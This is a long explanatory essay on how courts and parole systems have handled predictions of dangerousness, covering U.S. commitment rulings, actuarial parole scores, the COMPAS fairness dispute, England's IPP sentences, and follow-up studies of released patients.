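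The first reason is defensible, but it has the odd consequence that the state needs less proof because the evidence is weak. Burger also conceded that jurors may not understand the middle standard very well and that no directly relevant studies existed.

The second reason looks doubtful given the Court's own cases. Addington's mother and Donaldson's father had started the proceedings against their sons. Donaldson's friend tried for years to get him out and failed. Donaldson also repeatedly petitioned state and federal courts, but none of them held a hearing on the evidence. In a separate opinion in *O'Connor*, Burger had argued that the hospital staff could reasonably treat each of the state courts' refusals as approval for keeping Donaldson. Several layers of review can all miss the same mistake if each reviewer relies on the others.

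### Danger without illness

In 1984, a Louisiana court found Terry Foucha not guilty by reason of insanity of aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun, and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Four years later, the hospital's superintendent recommended his release. A doctor told the court that Foucha had recovered from a psychosis that drugs had probably caused. Foucha still had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not consider a mental disease, and he had been in several fights at the hospital. The doctor said he would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha would not be dangerous. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was safe, so the judge sent him back to the hospital.

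Hardly any honest doctor could certify this about anyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 660 passed the test and 30 of those still became violent, a risk of about 4.5%. Clinicians who might be blamed if someone they release becomes violent have even more reason to refuse.

In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision by five votes to four. Justice White wrote that the state could hold Foucha only while he was mentally ill and dangerous, and that it had to prove both. He noted that no witness had predicted that Foucha would be dangerous. If Foucha had assaulted other patients, Louisiana could have prosecuted him. The Court had previously allowed the government to detain people before trial solely because they were dangerous, but only on serious charges, for a limited time, and after a full hearing at which the government had to prove the danger.

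White warned that Louisiana's reasoning was "only a step away from substituting confinements for dangerousness for our present system". If an antisocial personality and a criminal past were enough to justify confinement, a state could hold many prisoners after their sentences ended. The ruling probably sets the strongest limit the Court has placed on predictions of danger, because even an accurate prediction would not have been enough.

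White still trusted the predictions themselves, writing in a footnote that psychiatric opinion was "reliable enough" to support both commitments and releases.

### Sexual offenders who have finished their sentences

Kansas tested this limit with a 1994 law on "sexually violent predators". The law let the state civilly commit people charged with or convicted of a sexually violent offense if a "mental abnormality" or "personality disorder" made them likely to commit more such offenses. The legislature said many of these people did not have the kind of mental illness that ordinary commitment required.

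Leroy Hendricks, the first person committed under the law, had repeatedly abused children since the 1950s. In 1965 a state hospital discharged him as "safe to be at large", and he soon abused two more children. By 1994 he had served nearly ten years of his latest sentence. He told the jury that he couldn't control his urges under stress and that the only sure way to stop him was for him "to die".

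Justice Clarence Thomas, who had dissented in *Foucha*, wrote the majority opinion in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), another five-to-four U.S. Supreme Court decision. He accepted that danger alone is ordinarily not enough for indefinite commitment, but held that the additional condition did not have to be a "mental illness" in the medical sense. A legislature could use its own term if the law covered only people who had difficulty controlling their dangerous behavior. The majority also decided that the confinement was not punishment, so Hendricks was not being punished twice for the same crime.

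Thomas emphasized the law's procedural protections. Kansas had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, provide a lawyer and an examination for people who couldn't afford them, and prove its case again after a year to continue the confinement. The confined person could ask for release at any time.

McHarry argues in *Sex Predator Laws* that *Hendricks* took the step toward confinement for dangerousness that *Foucha* had warned about. This goes slightly too far, since Kansas still had to prove a disorder. But the legislature could now define that disorder broadly and with danger in mind.

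Hendricks was also unusually easy to make predictions about. He had a record going back four decades and a diagnosis of pedophilia, and although he hoped not to abuse children again, he had testified that only death was sure to stop him. The ruling is much less useful to a court assessing a man with one conviction who says he has changed.

Michael Crane's case was harder. One day in 1993, he exposed himself to a tanning salon worker, then attacked a video store clerk and threatened to rape her. Psychologists diagnosed exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder, but the state's experts agreed that he was not completely unable to control himself. The Kansas Supreme Court therefore ruled that the state could not commit him.

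In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside that ruling by seven votes to two. It held that a state needed "proof of serious difficulty in controlling behavior", but didn't have to prove a total lack of control. Without that proof, commitment could become a way to punish ordinary repeat offenders for longer. Justice Stephen Breyer cited research suggesting that psychiatrists could diagnose antisocial personality disorder in 40 to 60% of male prisoners, so the diagnosis can't do much to separate a small, special group from other prisoners.

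Breyer admitted that nobody can show a lack of control with mathematical precision. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia asked what a judge should tell the jury, and whether jurors would have to find Crane "42% unable to control" himself. Scalia was joking, but his point was fair because the majority named no method for measuring self-control.

*Construing Crane*, an article on how state courts have applied the ruling, says that states must prove serious difficulty with control in addition to the disorder and the prediction that their statutes already required. In practice, courts do not always treat this as a separate question. Wisconsin's law, for example, did not mention control, which raised the question of whether a "substantial probability" of reoffending was enough to show serious difficulty (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2002). Within months, the state's supreme court decided in *State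 v. Laxton* (2002) that a jury that finds a disorder and a resulting probability of violence has implicitly found serious difficulty with control. On that reading, *Crane* adds little protection against a bad prediction, since the same mistake can satisfy both requirements.

### How likely is "likely"?

The Kansas law that the Court upheld in *Hendricks* applied to people "likely" to commit more sexual violence, but its definition of a predator gave no percentage or time period. States have defined the word differently. Washington's statute requires that the person "more probably than not" will reoffend if released. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Superior Court (Ghilotti)* (2002) that a "serious and well-founded risk" is enough, even if it is below 50%. Wisconsin later replaced its "substantial probability" standard with "more likely than not". A man with a 40% risk could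 therefore meet the standard in California but not in Washington.

The strength of proof required is separate from the size of the risk that must be proved. A Kansas jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt that the person is likely to reoffend, not that he will. This helps explain how Kansas juries could be satisfied under a standard that Burger had thought might be impossible to meet.

A juror might honestly find clear and convincing evidence that a man is "likely" to reoffend even though he probably won't. Suppose a state defines "likely" as a risk of at least 50%, and the juror is 75% sure that the man's risk is that high. If his risk is exactly 50% when the juror is right and close to zero when the juror is wrong, the overall chance that he will reoffend is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%.

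Actuarial tools entered these hearings in the years after *Hendricks*. One of the best known is Static-99, which Karl Hanson and David Thornton introduced in 1999. It scores ten facts about an offender, including his age, his earlier sexual offenses and whether any victim was a stranger. The evaluator then looks up how often past offenders with the same score reoffended. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *In re Commitment of R.S.* (2002) that experts could use such tools as part of a wider assessment. The Illinois Supreme Court found in *In re Commitment of Simons* (2004) that professionals in the field generally accepted them.

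A score gives the defense something definite to question, which Barefoot's lawyer didn't have, but it doesn't settle how high a risk counts as "likely." If 35% of past offenders with a certain score reoffended within ten years, an evaluator in California could argue that this is already enough. One in Washington would have to argue that this man's risk is higher than 35%, perhaps because many sexual offenses never reach the police, or because he refuses treatment. Both are sensible reasons to adjust the figure upward, but the evaluator may have to choose the size of the adjustment by clinical judgment, which only moves the guesswork to a later step.

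### Admitting that predictions are often wrong

The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged most plainly in *Heller v. Doe* (1993) that dangerousness is hard to predict. Kentucky required proof beyond a reasonable doubt to commit someone for mental illness but only clear and convincing evidence for what its law then called mental retardation. People committed under the lower standard argued that the difference was irrational.

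Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, upheld Kentucky's law. He reasoned that intellectual disability is easier to diagnose than mental illness, and that predictions of danger were plausibly more accurate for people with intellectual disabilities. Past behavior may be a poor guide for people with mental illness, and Kennedy found it "no surprise" that many psychiatric predictions of violence were wrong. Kentucky could therefore reasonably require more proof before committing people with mental illness.

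White joined this opinion 13 months after calling psychiatric opinion "reliable enough" in *Foucha*. The two statements can both be true if "enough" means a fairly low level of accuracy. But the Court never said what that level was, so nobody could show that a prediction had fallen below it.

The Court also treated the difficulty of diagnosing mental illness as a reason not to insist on the criminal standard of proof in *Addington*, but as a reason for a state to adopt that standard in *Heller*. Justice David Souter objected in his *Heller* dissent that the burden of proof should depend on how important it is to avoid a mistake, not on how difficult that is. People with intellectual disabilities lose as much as anyone else when a state locks them up. He seems to have the better argument, although the majority applied a very lenient test that didn't require a state to produce any evidence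 for its reasons.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois also considered the research on predictive accuracy in *United States ex rel. Mathew v. Nelson* (1978), a challenge to commitments made without proof of a recent dangerous act. The court noted that the studies counted only violence that led to legal proceedings and ignored any treatment people had received before release. Most of the studies also looked at convicted criminals, many of whom were not mentally ill. No study had followed mentally ill people who had been judged dangerous but not confined.

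The court rejected the challenge. The criticisms are good, and the missing study is a clear example of selective labels, but they show only that nobody knew how accurate the predictions were.

### Can procedure make up for a weak prediction?

A judge at a commitment hearing has to decide whether to commit the person, and without an expert would have to predict dangerousness from only police reports, hospital records and the family's testimony. Even a rather weak expert opinion may improve on that prediction. Refusing to commit someone can also harm that person, who may badly need care, and anyone they go on to hurt. This argument is good for the short emergency commitments that Blackmun had in mind in *Barefoot*, but much weaker for a sexual offender whom the state may hold for decades.

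The extra conditions can also improve the predictions. Suppose that requiring a past offense and a disorder narrows the field to a group in which 30% of people would reoffend, compared with 10% in the original example. The same 70% test would then be correct for half of the people it flags, up from 21%. The disorder requirement may therefore help, provided that the disorder is associated with a higher risk and the definition isn't so broad that it covers half the prison population.

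The main objection is that a fair hearing can't make up for an expert's invalid method of predicting dangerousness. A lawyer, a jury and a high standard of proof help only if something in the evidence separates dangerous people from harmless ones.

Periodic review has a similar limitation. In the original example, the test wrongly flagged 270 harmless people. If each yearly review were a fresh test with the same accuracy, 81 of them would still be confined after one review and about 24 after two. Two reviews would therefore correct most of the errors, but they would also release about half of the 70 people who really were dangerous. If the reviewer instead scores the same old convictions with the same tool, the result will hardly change and nearly all 270 will stay confined. Real reviews probably fall somewhere between these extremes. New evidence about someone in custody is also often hard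 to interpret. For example, a man who abused children can't show much restraint in a building where there are no children.

*Insane Fear*, a critique of *Hendricks*, predicted that the ruling would have one good effect. Because it loosened the requirement of mental illness, attention would turn to defining danger strictly and to requiring predictions that experts could make with great confidence. This seems too optimistic, at least in California, where people can be committed even if their predicted risk is below 50%.

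Courts could have excluded unreliable predictions instead of adding procedural safeguards, particularly in states that adopted the *Daubert* test. Alexander Scherr, a law professor, surveyed the cases in *Daubert & Danger* (2003) and found no appellate court that had excluded an expert's prediction of danger from a commitment case. The Illinois decision a year later fits that pattern. *Coble* did reject a psychiatrist's prediction in 2010, but that was a death penalty case. There may well be an exception somewhere in the fifty state court systems, especially since Scherr's survey is more than twenty years old, but no such ruling seems to have become a leading case.

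## Court rulings on statistical risk scores in parole and sentencing

Parole boards used statistical scores long before they were used in commitment hearings, and a corruption scandal helped lead to their adoption. In 1926, prisoners escaping from an Illinois prison killed a deputy warden. Police then found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. According to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026), the governor appointed a group of experts, including the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, to review the system.

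Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons by 21 facts, such as type of offense and work history. He calculated what share of the men in each category violated parole. A man got one point for every category he belonged to that had a below-average violation rate. At Joliet prison, the average violation rate was 28.4%. The rate was 12.2% for men who had worked regularly and 24.3% for those who had worked irregularly, so men in both groups got a point. Men with only casual work (30.3%) or no work record (44.4%) did not.

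Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the results for 1,000 men from Joliet:

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 man (1.5%) |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 men (2.2%) |
| 13 | 91 | 8 men (8.8%) |
| 12 | 106 | 16 men (15.1%) |
| 11 | 110 | 25 men (22.7%) |
| 10 | 88 | 30 men (34.1%) |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 men (43.9%) |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 men (67.1%) |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 men (76.0%) |

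The worst group violated parole about 50 times as often as the best one. But most men were in between, and only 110 men had fewer than seven points, the range where violation was more likely than not. A board that refused parole to those 110 would have prevented about 76 of the 285 violations and kept 34 men in prison needlessly. If it had refused everyone with fewer than ten points, it would have prevented 202 violations but also held 195 men who obeyed the rules. Many of the violations were also minor, so the table predicted trouble on parole in general and only partly predicted danger.

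Someone who predicted that every man would succeed would have been wrong 285 times. Predicting failure for the men with fewer than seven points would have cut the number of mistakes to 243, about 15% fewer. Schuessler reports that in 1949 Ohlin and Duncan made this comparison for 22 published tables and found an average improvement of 16%.

Illinois began using the tables in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) explained that the parole board received the violation rate for each prisoner's group along with a psychiatrist's report and other information. He warned the board not to use the rate mechanically, since nobody could know whether a particular man in a group with a 30% rate would be among those who violated parole. He also reported that violations at one institution were 24.4% below what the table predicted, which he partly credited to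 careful selection and better supervision.

Later researchers found a similar gap but viewed it less favorably. Hakeem checked a revised Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that violation rates were consistently lower than predicted. A prisoner may stay in prison because the table overstates his risk. Ohlin's solution was to update the table every year with the latest parolees' results, which is sensible but makes a score's accuracy depend on the latest revision.

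Burgess's 21 facts included race or nationality and a man's "social type", such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. A prosecutor who offered race or nationality to a jury today as evidence of dangerousness would face a challenge under *Buck v. Davis*. Stevenson and Cox point out that nearly all the facts were fixed by the time of sentencing. The main exception was the man's punishment record in prison. A prisoner who reformed could therefore do little to improve his score, even though parole was supposed to reward reform.

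### The federal Salient Factor Score

The U.S. Board of Parole, which decided when to release federal prisoners, adopted a version of Burgess's method in 1973. Hoffman and Beck built it from the records of 902 people released from federal prisons in 1970 (*Parole Decision-Making*, 1974). They started with 66 possible predictors and kept nine. A prisoner got two points for no prior convictions or one point for one or two, and prior incarcerations were scored the same way. The other seven items were worth one point each, and included a first commitment at 18 or older, recent employment, a high school education and a plan to live with a spouse or children. The maximum score was 11.

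Hoffman and Beck left out some facts that predicted failure, such as arrests that never led to a conviction, because they thought using them against an individual would be unethical. They then tested the score on 1,581 other released prisoners. Success meant two years without a new sentence of at least 60 days, a return to prison for breaking the rules or an outstanding warrant for absconding. The success rate was 55.4% in the lowest of the four bands, "poor", 68.4% in "fair", 79.1% in "good" and 91.2% in "very good".

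So most of the people labeled poor risks did fine on parole. The board reduced this problem by not relying on the score alone. It combined the four risk bands with six levels of offense seriousness to set a usual range of prison time. Examiners could go outside the range if they explained why and another examiner agreed. They could also replace the score with their own clinical judgment if they justified this in writing.

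Hoffman and Beck compared the score to a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, which doesn't establish whether it will rain today but can help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. They argued that a board making thousands of decisions will make mistakes, and that the fairest policy is the one that makes the fewest. This is a good argument for using a score, but it treats a needless year in prison and a new crime as equally bad mistakes. A board that considers one worse could reasonably prefer a policy that makes more mistakes overall but fewer of that kind.

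*A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) tested a later version on people sentenced in federal courts in 1992 and found an AUC of 0.73. The sentencing guidelines' measure of criminal history, which leaves out age on policy grounds, had an AUC of 0.70. Adding age to it nearly eliminated the difference. The federal sentencing commission had therefore accepted slightly worse predictions to avoid punishing people for being young.

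Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed after October 1987, but parole rules that CustomsMobile reproduced in February 2026 still require the score for some prisoners.

### How much freedom parole boards have

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the Constitution did not require Nebraska's parole board to use a formula or to show that its predictions were accurate. Prisoners had complained that the state refused them parole without a fair procedure. The board read each prisoner's file and held a short interview at least once a year. Only prisoners who looked like good candidates got a second hearing, where they could bring witnesses and a lawyer. A federal appeals court had ordered a formal hearing for every eligible prisoner and a full account of the facts behind each refusal.

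Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, reversed that order. He reasoned that a valid conviction takes away a person's right to freedom until the sentence ends, so the possibility of parole is "no more than a mere hope". Revoking parole is different, because the person already has a life outside and the board must first decide whether they broke a rule. The decision to grant parole depends on a prediction and on the board members' experience, and no set of facts requires them to grant it.

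Nebraska's statute said the board "shall" release an eligible prisoner unless one of four reasons applied, including a substantial risk of breaking parole. Burger accepted that this wording gave prisoners some constitutional protection, but thought an interview and a statement of reasons were enough. The board didn't have to identify the evidence it relied on.

In *Board of Pardons v. Allen* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a statute can create this kind of protection even though parole decisions are subjective and predictive. But the protection is limited, because the Court held in *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011) that federal judges can ask only whether a prisoner had a chance to speak and received reasons, not whether the evidence supported denying parole.

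Burger thought a review of the file was an adequate safeguard against serious mistakes. This seems too trusting, since Hoffman and Beck had warned five years earlier that prison files often contained inaccurate or even contradictory information. A prisoner who doesn't know which entry counted against him can't correct it. If the board uses a published score, he can at least see that it counted three convictions when he has only two.

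### A secret formula

That advantage disappears if the formula is secret. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to taking the car. Judge Scott Horne gave him six years in prison, plus two and a half for violating his parole, according to ProPublica. Horne mentioned that a program called COMPAS had rated Loomis a "high risk to the community".

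COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool whose maker, then called Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a *Harvard Law Review* comment, notes that such scores were becoming common in the background reports judges read before sentencing. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't challenge a calculation he wasn't allowed to see. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

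The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, since it came from his own answers and public records. She accepted the use of sex as a factor in the score because it made the predictions more accurate. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the court also found no violation because Horne had relied on other, independent factors.

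The court barred judges from using the score to decide how long or severe a sentence should be, and required them to explain what else supports the decision. Judges can still use the score to help with other choices, such as whether someone is suitable for a program outside prison. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, officials must attach warnings telling judges that the formula is proprietary, that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk.

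The argument that Loomis could check the inputs is weak. Anyone can check the weights and the addition in the Texas prison formula, but Loomis could only confirm that the company had his age right. Even specialists disagree about how COMPAS works. Van Dijck (2022), in *Predicting Recidivism Risk Meets AI Act*, treats it as machine learning, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. An AI developer whose model became evidence in court might well invoke trade secrecy too.

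The warnings are better than nothing, but they don't help a judge decide how far to discount a score. If nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, its predictions there might be nearly right or badly wrong. The rule that the score may not determine the sentence is also easy to satisfy, because a judge can nearly always list other reasons. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The majority had denied Northpointe's request to file a brief, which Abrahamson would have granted.

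In practice, the scores may matter less than either side feared, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review finds at most modest effects on sentencing.

### Who has to check that a tool works?

The Supreme Court of Canada was more demanding in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) man, had spent more than 30 years in prison for murder and attempted murder. The prison service assessed him with five psychological and actuarial tools, including Static-99 and a checklist for psychopathy. Ewert argued that researchers had developed these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people.

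Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that this covers test scores as well as facts such as dates and convictions. The prison service had broken the law because it had known about the concerns since 2000 and kept using the tools without researching whether those concerns were justified.

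Two justices disagreed on this point. They read the statute as a requirement to keep proper records, which a prison service meets by recording a score accurately. That is a plausible reading of a rule about information, but it would let the service keep meaningless scores as long as it recorded them accurately.

Under the ruling, the service had to investigate whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous people and, depending on the results, might have to change them or stop using them. The Court did not ban the tools or find that they were biased against Indigenous prisoners, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

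*Ewert* requires the institution that uses a tool to check it. Ewert won without proving that his scores were wrong, whereas Loomis had to challenge a formula he couldn't see. The *Ewert* approach seems clearly better, because a prison service has the records of thousands of people and a prisoner has only his own. But Ewert won under a Canadian statute, so a prisoner elsewhere might not get the same result.

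### Can a score be equally fair to two groups?

An institution that checks whether a tool works equally well for two groups has to decide what "equally well" means, and the dispute over COMPAS showed that this is harder than it looks.

Seven weeks before the *Loomis* ruling, the journalists Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues published *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. They compared thousands of defendants' scores with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score.

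Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for defendants of any race. Among those with such scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their numbers right. The journalists compared false positive rates among harmless people, while the company compared positive predictive values among flagged people. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), gave the equation that connects them:

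false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the test misses. The derivation starts with the people the test flags correctly, who make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing that by 1 − *p* gives the share of harmless people who are wrongly flagged.

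Now take two groups with different base rates, and a test that catches 60% of reoffenders and has a predictive value of 60% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

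Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but non-reoffenders are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so more of its members are flagged, including more non-reoffenders. It also has fewer non-reoffenders overall, so a larger share of them is flagged.

To lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, the test could wrongly flag only 50 people in that group. To keep the predictive value at 60%, it could then correctly flag only 75, so it would miss 85% of group A's reoffenders but only 40% of group B's. If it still correctly flagged 300 reoffenders in group A, its predictive value would be 86% there and 60% in group B. When base rates differ, an imperfect test therefore can't have equal predictive values and equal false positive rates unless it misses a larger share of reoffenders in one group.

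In Broward County, the base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With everything else equal, the formula implies that the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. The difference in base rates therefore explains much of the gap but not all of it.

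A judge who wants to know what a high score means will care most about predictive value, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend will care about the chance of being wrongly flagged. The formula doesn't determine which of them is right. It applies equally to a psychiatrist's predictions, so the problem would remain without the software.

The best objection to Northpointe's defense is that the study counted new arrests and charges rather than new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same behavior, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the similar predictive values are less reassuring than they look.

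COMPAS is also not accurate enough for courts to tolerate these problems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, and they note that few studies report calibration. In one experiment, people with no training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

### Presuming that someone is dangerous

From April 2005, judges in England and Wales had to impose a sentence called imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on adults convicted of certain violent or sexual offenses if there was a "significant risk" that they would cause serious harm by offending again. If the offender had a previous conviction for any of more than 150 listed offenses, the judge had to assume that this risk existed unless that assumption would be unreasonable.

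The presumption worked like an actuarial tool with one item, but it had no data behind it, whereas Burgess had counted how often men with each kind of record failed on parole. Parliament gave everyone with two listed convictions the same starting prediction, whether the earlier one was for rape or a fairly minor assault. In *R v Lang* (2005), the Court of Appeal softened the presumption by telling judges that a significant risk had to be more than a mere possibility, and that they could find the presumption unreasonable after looking at the facts.

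Each prisoner got a minimum term as punishment, sometimes shorter than two years. After that, the Parole Board could order release only if it was satisfied that confinement was no longer necessary to protect the public. Any doubt therefore counted against the prisoner, much as it had against Terry Foucha when Louisiana told him to prove he was safe. Prisoners usually had to complete courses to show that they had changed, but prisons had far too few places. In *James, Wells and Lee v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that the state had detained three men arbitrarily after their minimum terms ended, because it had not given them reasonable access to the courses they needed.

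The government had expected the IPP sentence to add about 900 people to the prison population, but courts imposed it more than 8,000 times. In 2008, Parliament removed the presumption and generally limited the sentence to people whose minimum term would be at least two years. It abolished IPP in 2012, but only for people not yet sentenced.

At the end of March 2025, about 2,500 people were still in prison under IPP sentences. The total had fallen by around 250 in a year, so it is probably lower now. Roughly 1,000 of the 2,500 had never been released. Nearly all of them had served their minimum terms and were still in prison because the Parole Board was not satisfied that they were safe. The others had been released and then recalled, which can happen for breaking release conditions without committing a new crime.

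## What people judged dangerous did after release

Some of the IPP prisoners who have never been released are probably safe, but nobody can find out which ones, or how many, while they are in prison.

This is the problem of selective labels. A "label" is the known outcome that a machine-learning program learns from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and illustrates it with bail. A defendant released on bail may come to court, skip the trial or commit another crime. A defendant in jail has almost no chance to do the last two, so the judge's decision changes the outcome the judge was trying to predict. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a jailed defendant's appearance in court is a result of the detention and doesn't show whether he would have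 come on his own.

Researchers can try to estimate the missing outcomes, but every method relies on assumptions that nobody can check. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one approach, which is to assume that a person whom several decision-makers consistently turn down would have done badly. This takes for granted that the decision-makers are right. A better approach uses the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges. If a strict judge and a lenient one get similar defendants, the lenient judge's extra releases show what some of the strict judge's detainees would have done. But this method can't estimate outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

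Nobody can find out how often people judged dangerous become violent after release without releasing some whom the experts want to keep. The psychologist John Monahan made this point in *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981) about people the police refer for civil commitment as dangerous. Few hospitals would volunteer to release such people, but courts have occasionally done something similar by accident, when a ruling about legal procedure freed or moved a whole group at once. Because the staff can't hold back the people they fear most, what happens after such a ruling is the best available test of their predictions.

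### The Baxstrom patients

In 1958, a New York court sentenced Johnnie Baxstrom to at most three years for assault. The state later moved him to a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners and kept him there after his sentence ended, because psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had denied him the jury trial and review of his dangerousness that other people facing commitment could get. New York then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 ordinary ones. The staff there prepared for violence by setting up secure wards and taking judo lessons.

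*Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973), by the sociologist Henry Steadman, reports that only 26 of the 967 patients (2.7%) returned to a secure hospital in the next four years. This figure, often quoted as "about 3%", counts only returns, and a patient could hit someone without being sent back. Steadman's team therefore looked more closely at 199 of the men and all 47 women. About 20% had a record of assault, in a hospital or outside. Of the 121 people in this sample who were released into the community, police arrested 21 over an average of 28.5 months, and courts convicted nine, only one of them for a violent crime.

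The psychiatrists had done better than chance, though. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients from the same hospitals for transfer. Only 6% of those patients had a later assault on record, so the patients they held back were about three times as likely to have one. Part of the gap probably comes from age, since the approved men were 58 on average and the Baxstrom men 48, and more of the approved patients died during the study. But psychiatrists are allowed to take age into account. They seem to have ranked the patients by risk fairly sensibly and then set the threshold for holding them too low, so that New York kept four patients with no later assault on record in maximum security for every patient with one.

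The psychiatrist Jonas Rappeport, in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"* (1973), accepted that the predictions were wrong by 1966 but suggested they had merely gone out of date. The patients had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, and people usually become less violent as they age. If the patients had stayed only four years, he thought, the predictions might have looked more realistic. He also thought that people who have been through a long, unpleasant confinement will do almost anything to avoid going back.

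The patients' age is a good reason not to apply the Baxstrom figures to a 25-year-old who has just arrived at a hospital. Steadman gave a similar warning, and the 26 patients who went back were 33 on average, much younger than the rest. But the patients' age does little to justify what the hospitals did, because they were still acting on the old predictions when the Court stopped them.

A more serious limitation is that half of the patients were still in ordinary hospitals four and a half years later, where staff could watch and treat them. The transfer showed that most of the patients did not need maximum security, but it is weaker evidence of what all 967 would have done if New York had released them outright.

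Steadman's team also tried to work out, after the fact, which patients had been dangerous. Age and a 15-point score for criminal history were the only background facts that distinguished the 26 who went back, and more than 90% of the patients who scored nine or higher never went back. *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* (Monahan, 1978) summarizes a later analysis of the patients who reached the community, in which researchers picked out those who were under 50 and scored at least five. Even in this group, at least two patients were harmless for each one who was dangerous, so the best guess about any patient was still that he would not be violent.

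### The Dixon patients

In 1971, a federal court ruled in *Dixon v. Attorney General* that Pennsylvania had unconstitutionally committed patients to a maximum-security hospital. In *The Criminally Insane* (1979), Thornberry and Jacoby followed the 586 patients the hospital had to release, whom it did not consider cured. Within four years of release, 14% had assaulted someone in the community, according to a summary in *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, 1989).

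Monahan gives the same percentage but for a group of 438, probably because some of the 586 never reached the community. That would mean about 60 violent people instead of about 80. Either way, roughly six out of seven had no recorded assault. These patients are a somewhat better test of how people judged dangerous behave in the community than the Baxstrom group.

### Where "one in three" comes from

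In his 1981 book, Monahan concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in "no more than one out of three" predictions of violence. This became the most famous statistic in the field, and Justice Blackmun relied on it in *Barefoot*. *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (Mossman, 2000) reprints Monahan's full sentence, which covers only predictions over several years about people in institutions who had already been violent and had a diagnosis of mental illness.

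Monahan had collected most of the evidence for his 1978 paper. Besides the Baxstrom and Dixon studies, he included three others that tested clinicians' predictions. Kozol and colleagues had at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examine each of almost 600 offenders. The Patuxent Institution in Maryland reported on patients whom courts had released against its staff's advice. Cocozza and Steadman followed New York defendants who were unfit to stand trial, after two psychiatrists had assessed each one.

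| Study | People judged dangerous | Share who later did the predicted thing | Years followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozol | 49 | 34.7% | 5 |
| Patuxent | 221 | 46.0% (any new offense) | 3 |
| Baxstrom | 967 | 20.0% | 4 |
| Dixon | 438 | 14.0% | 4 |
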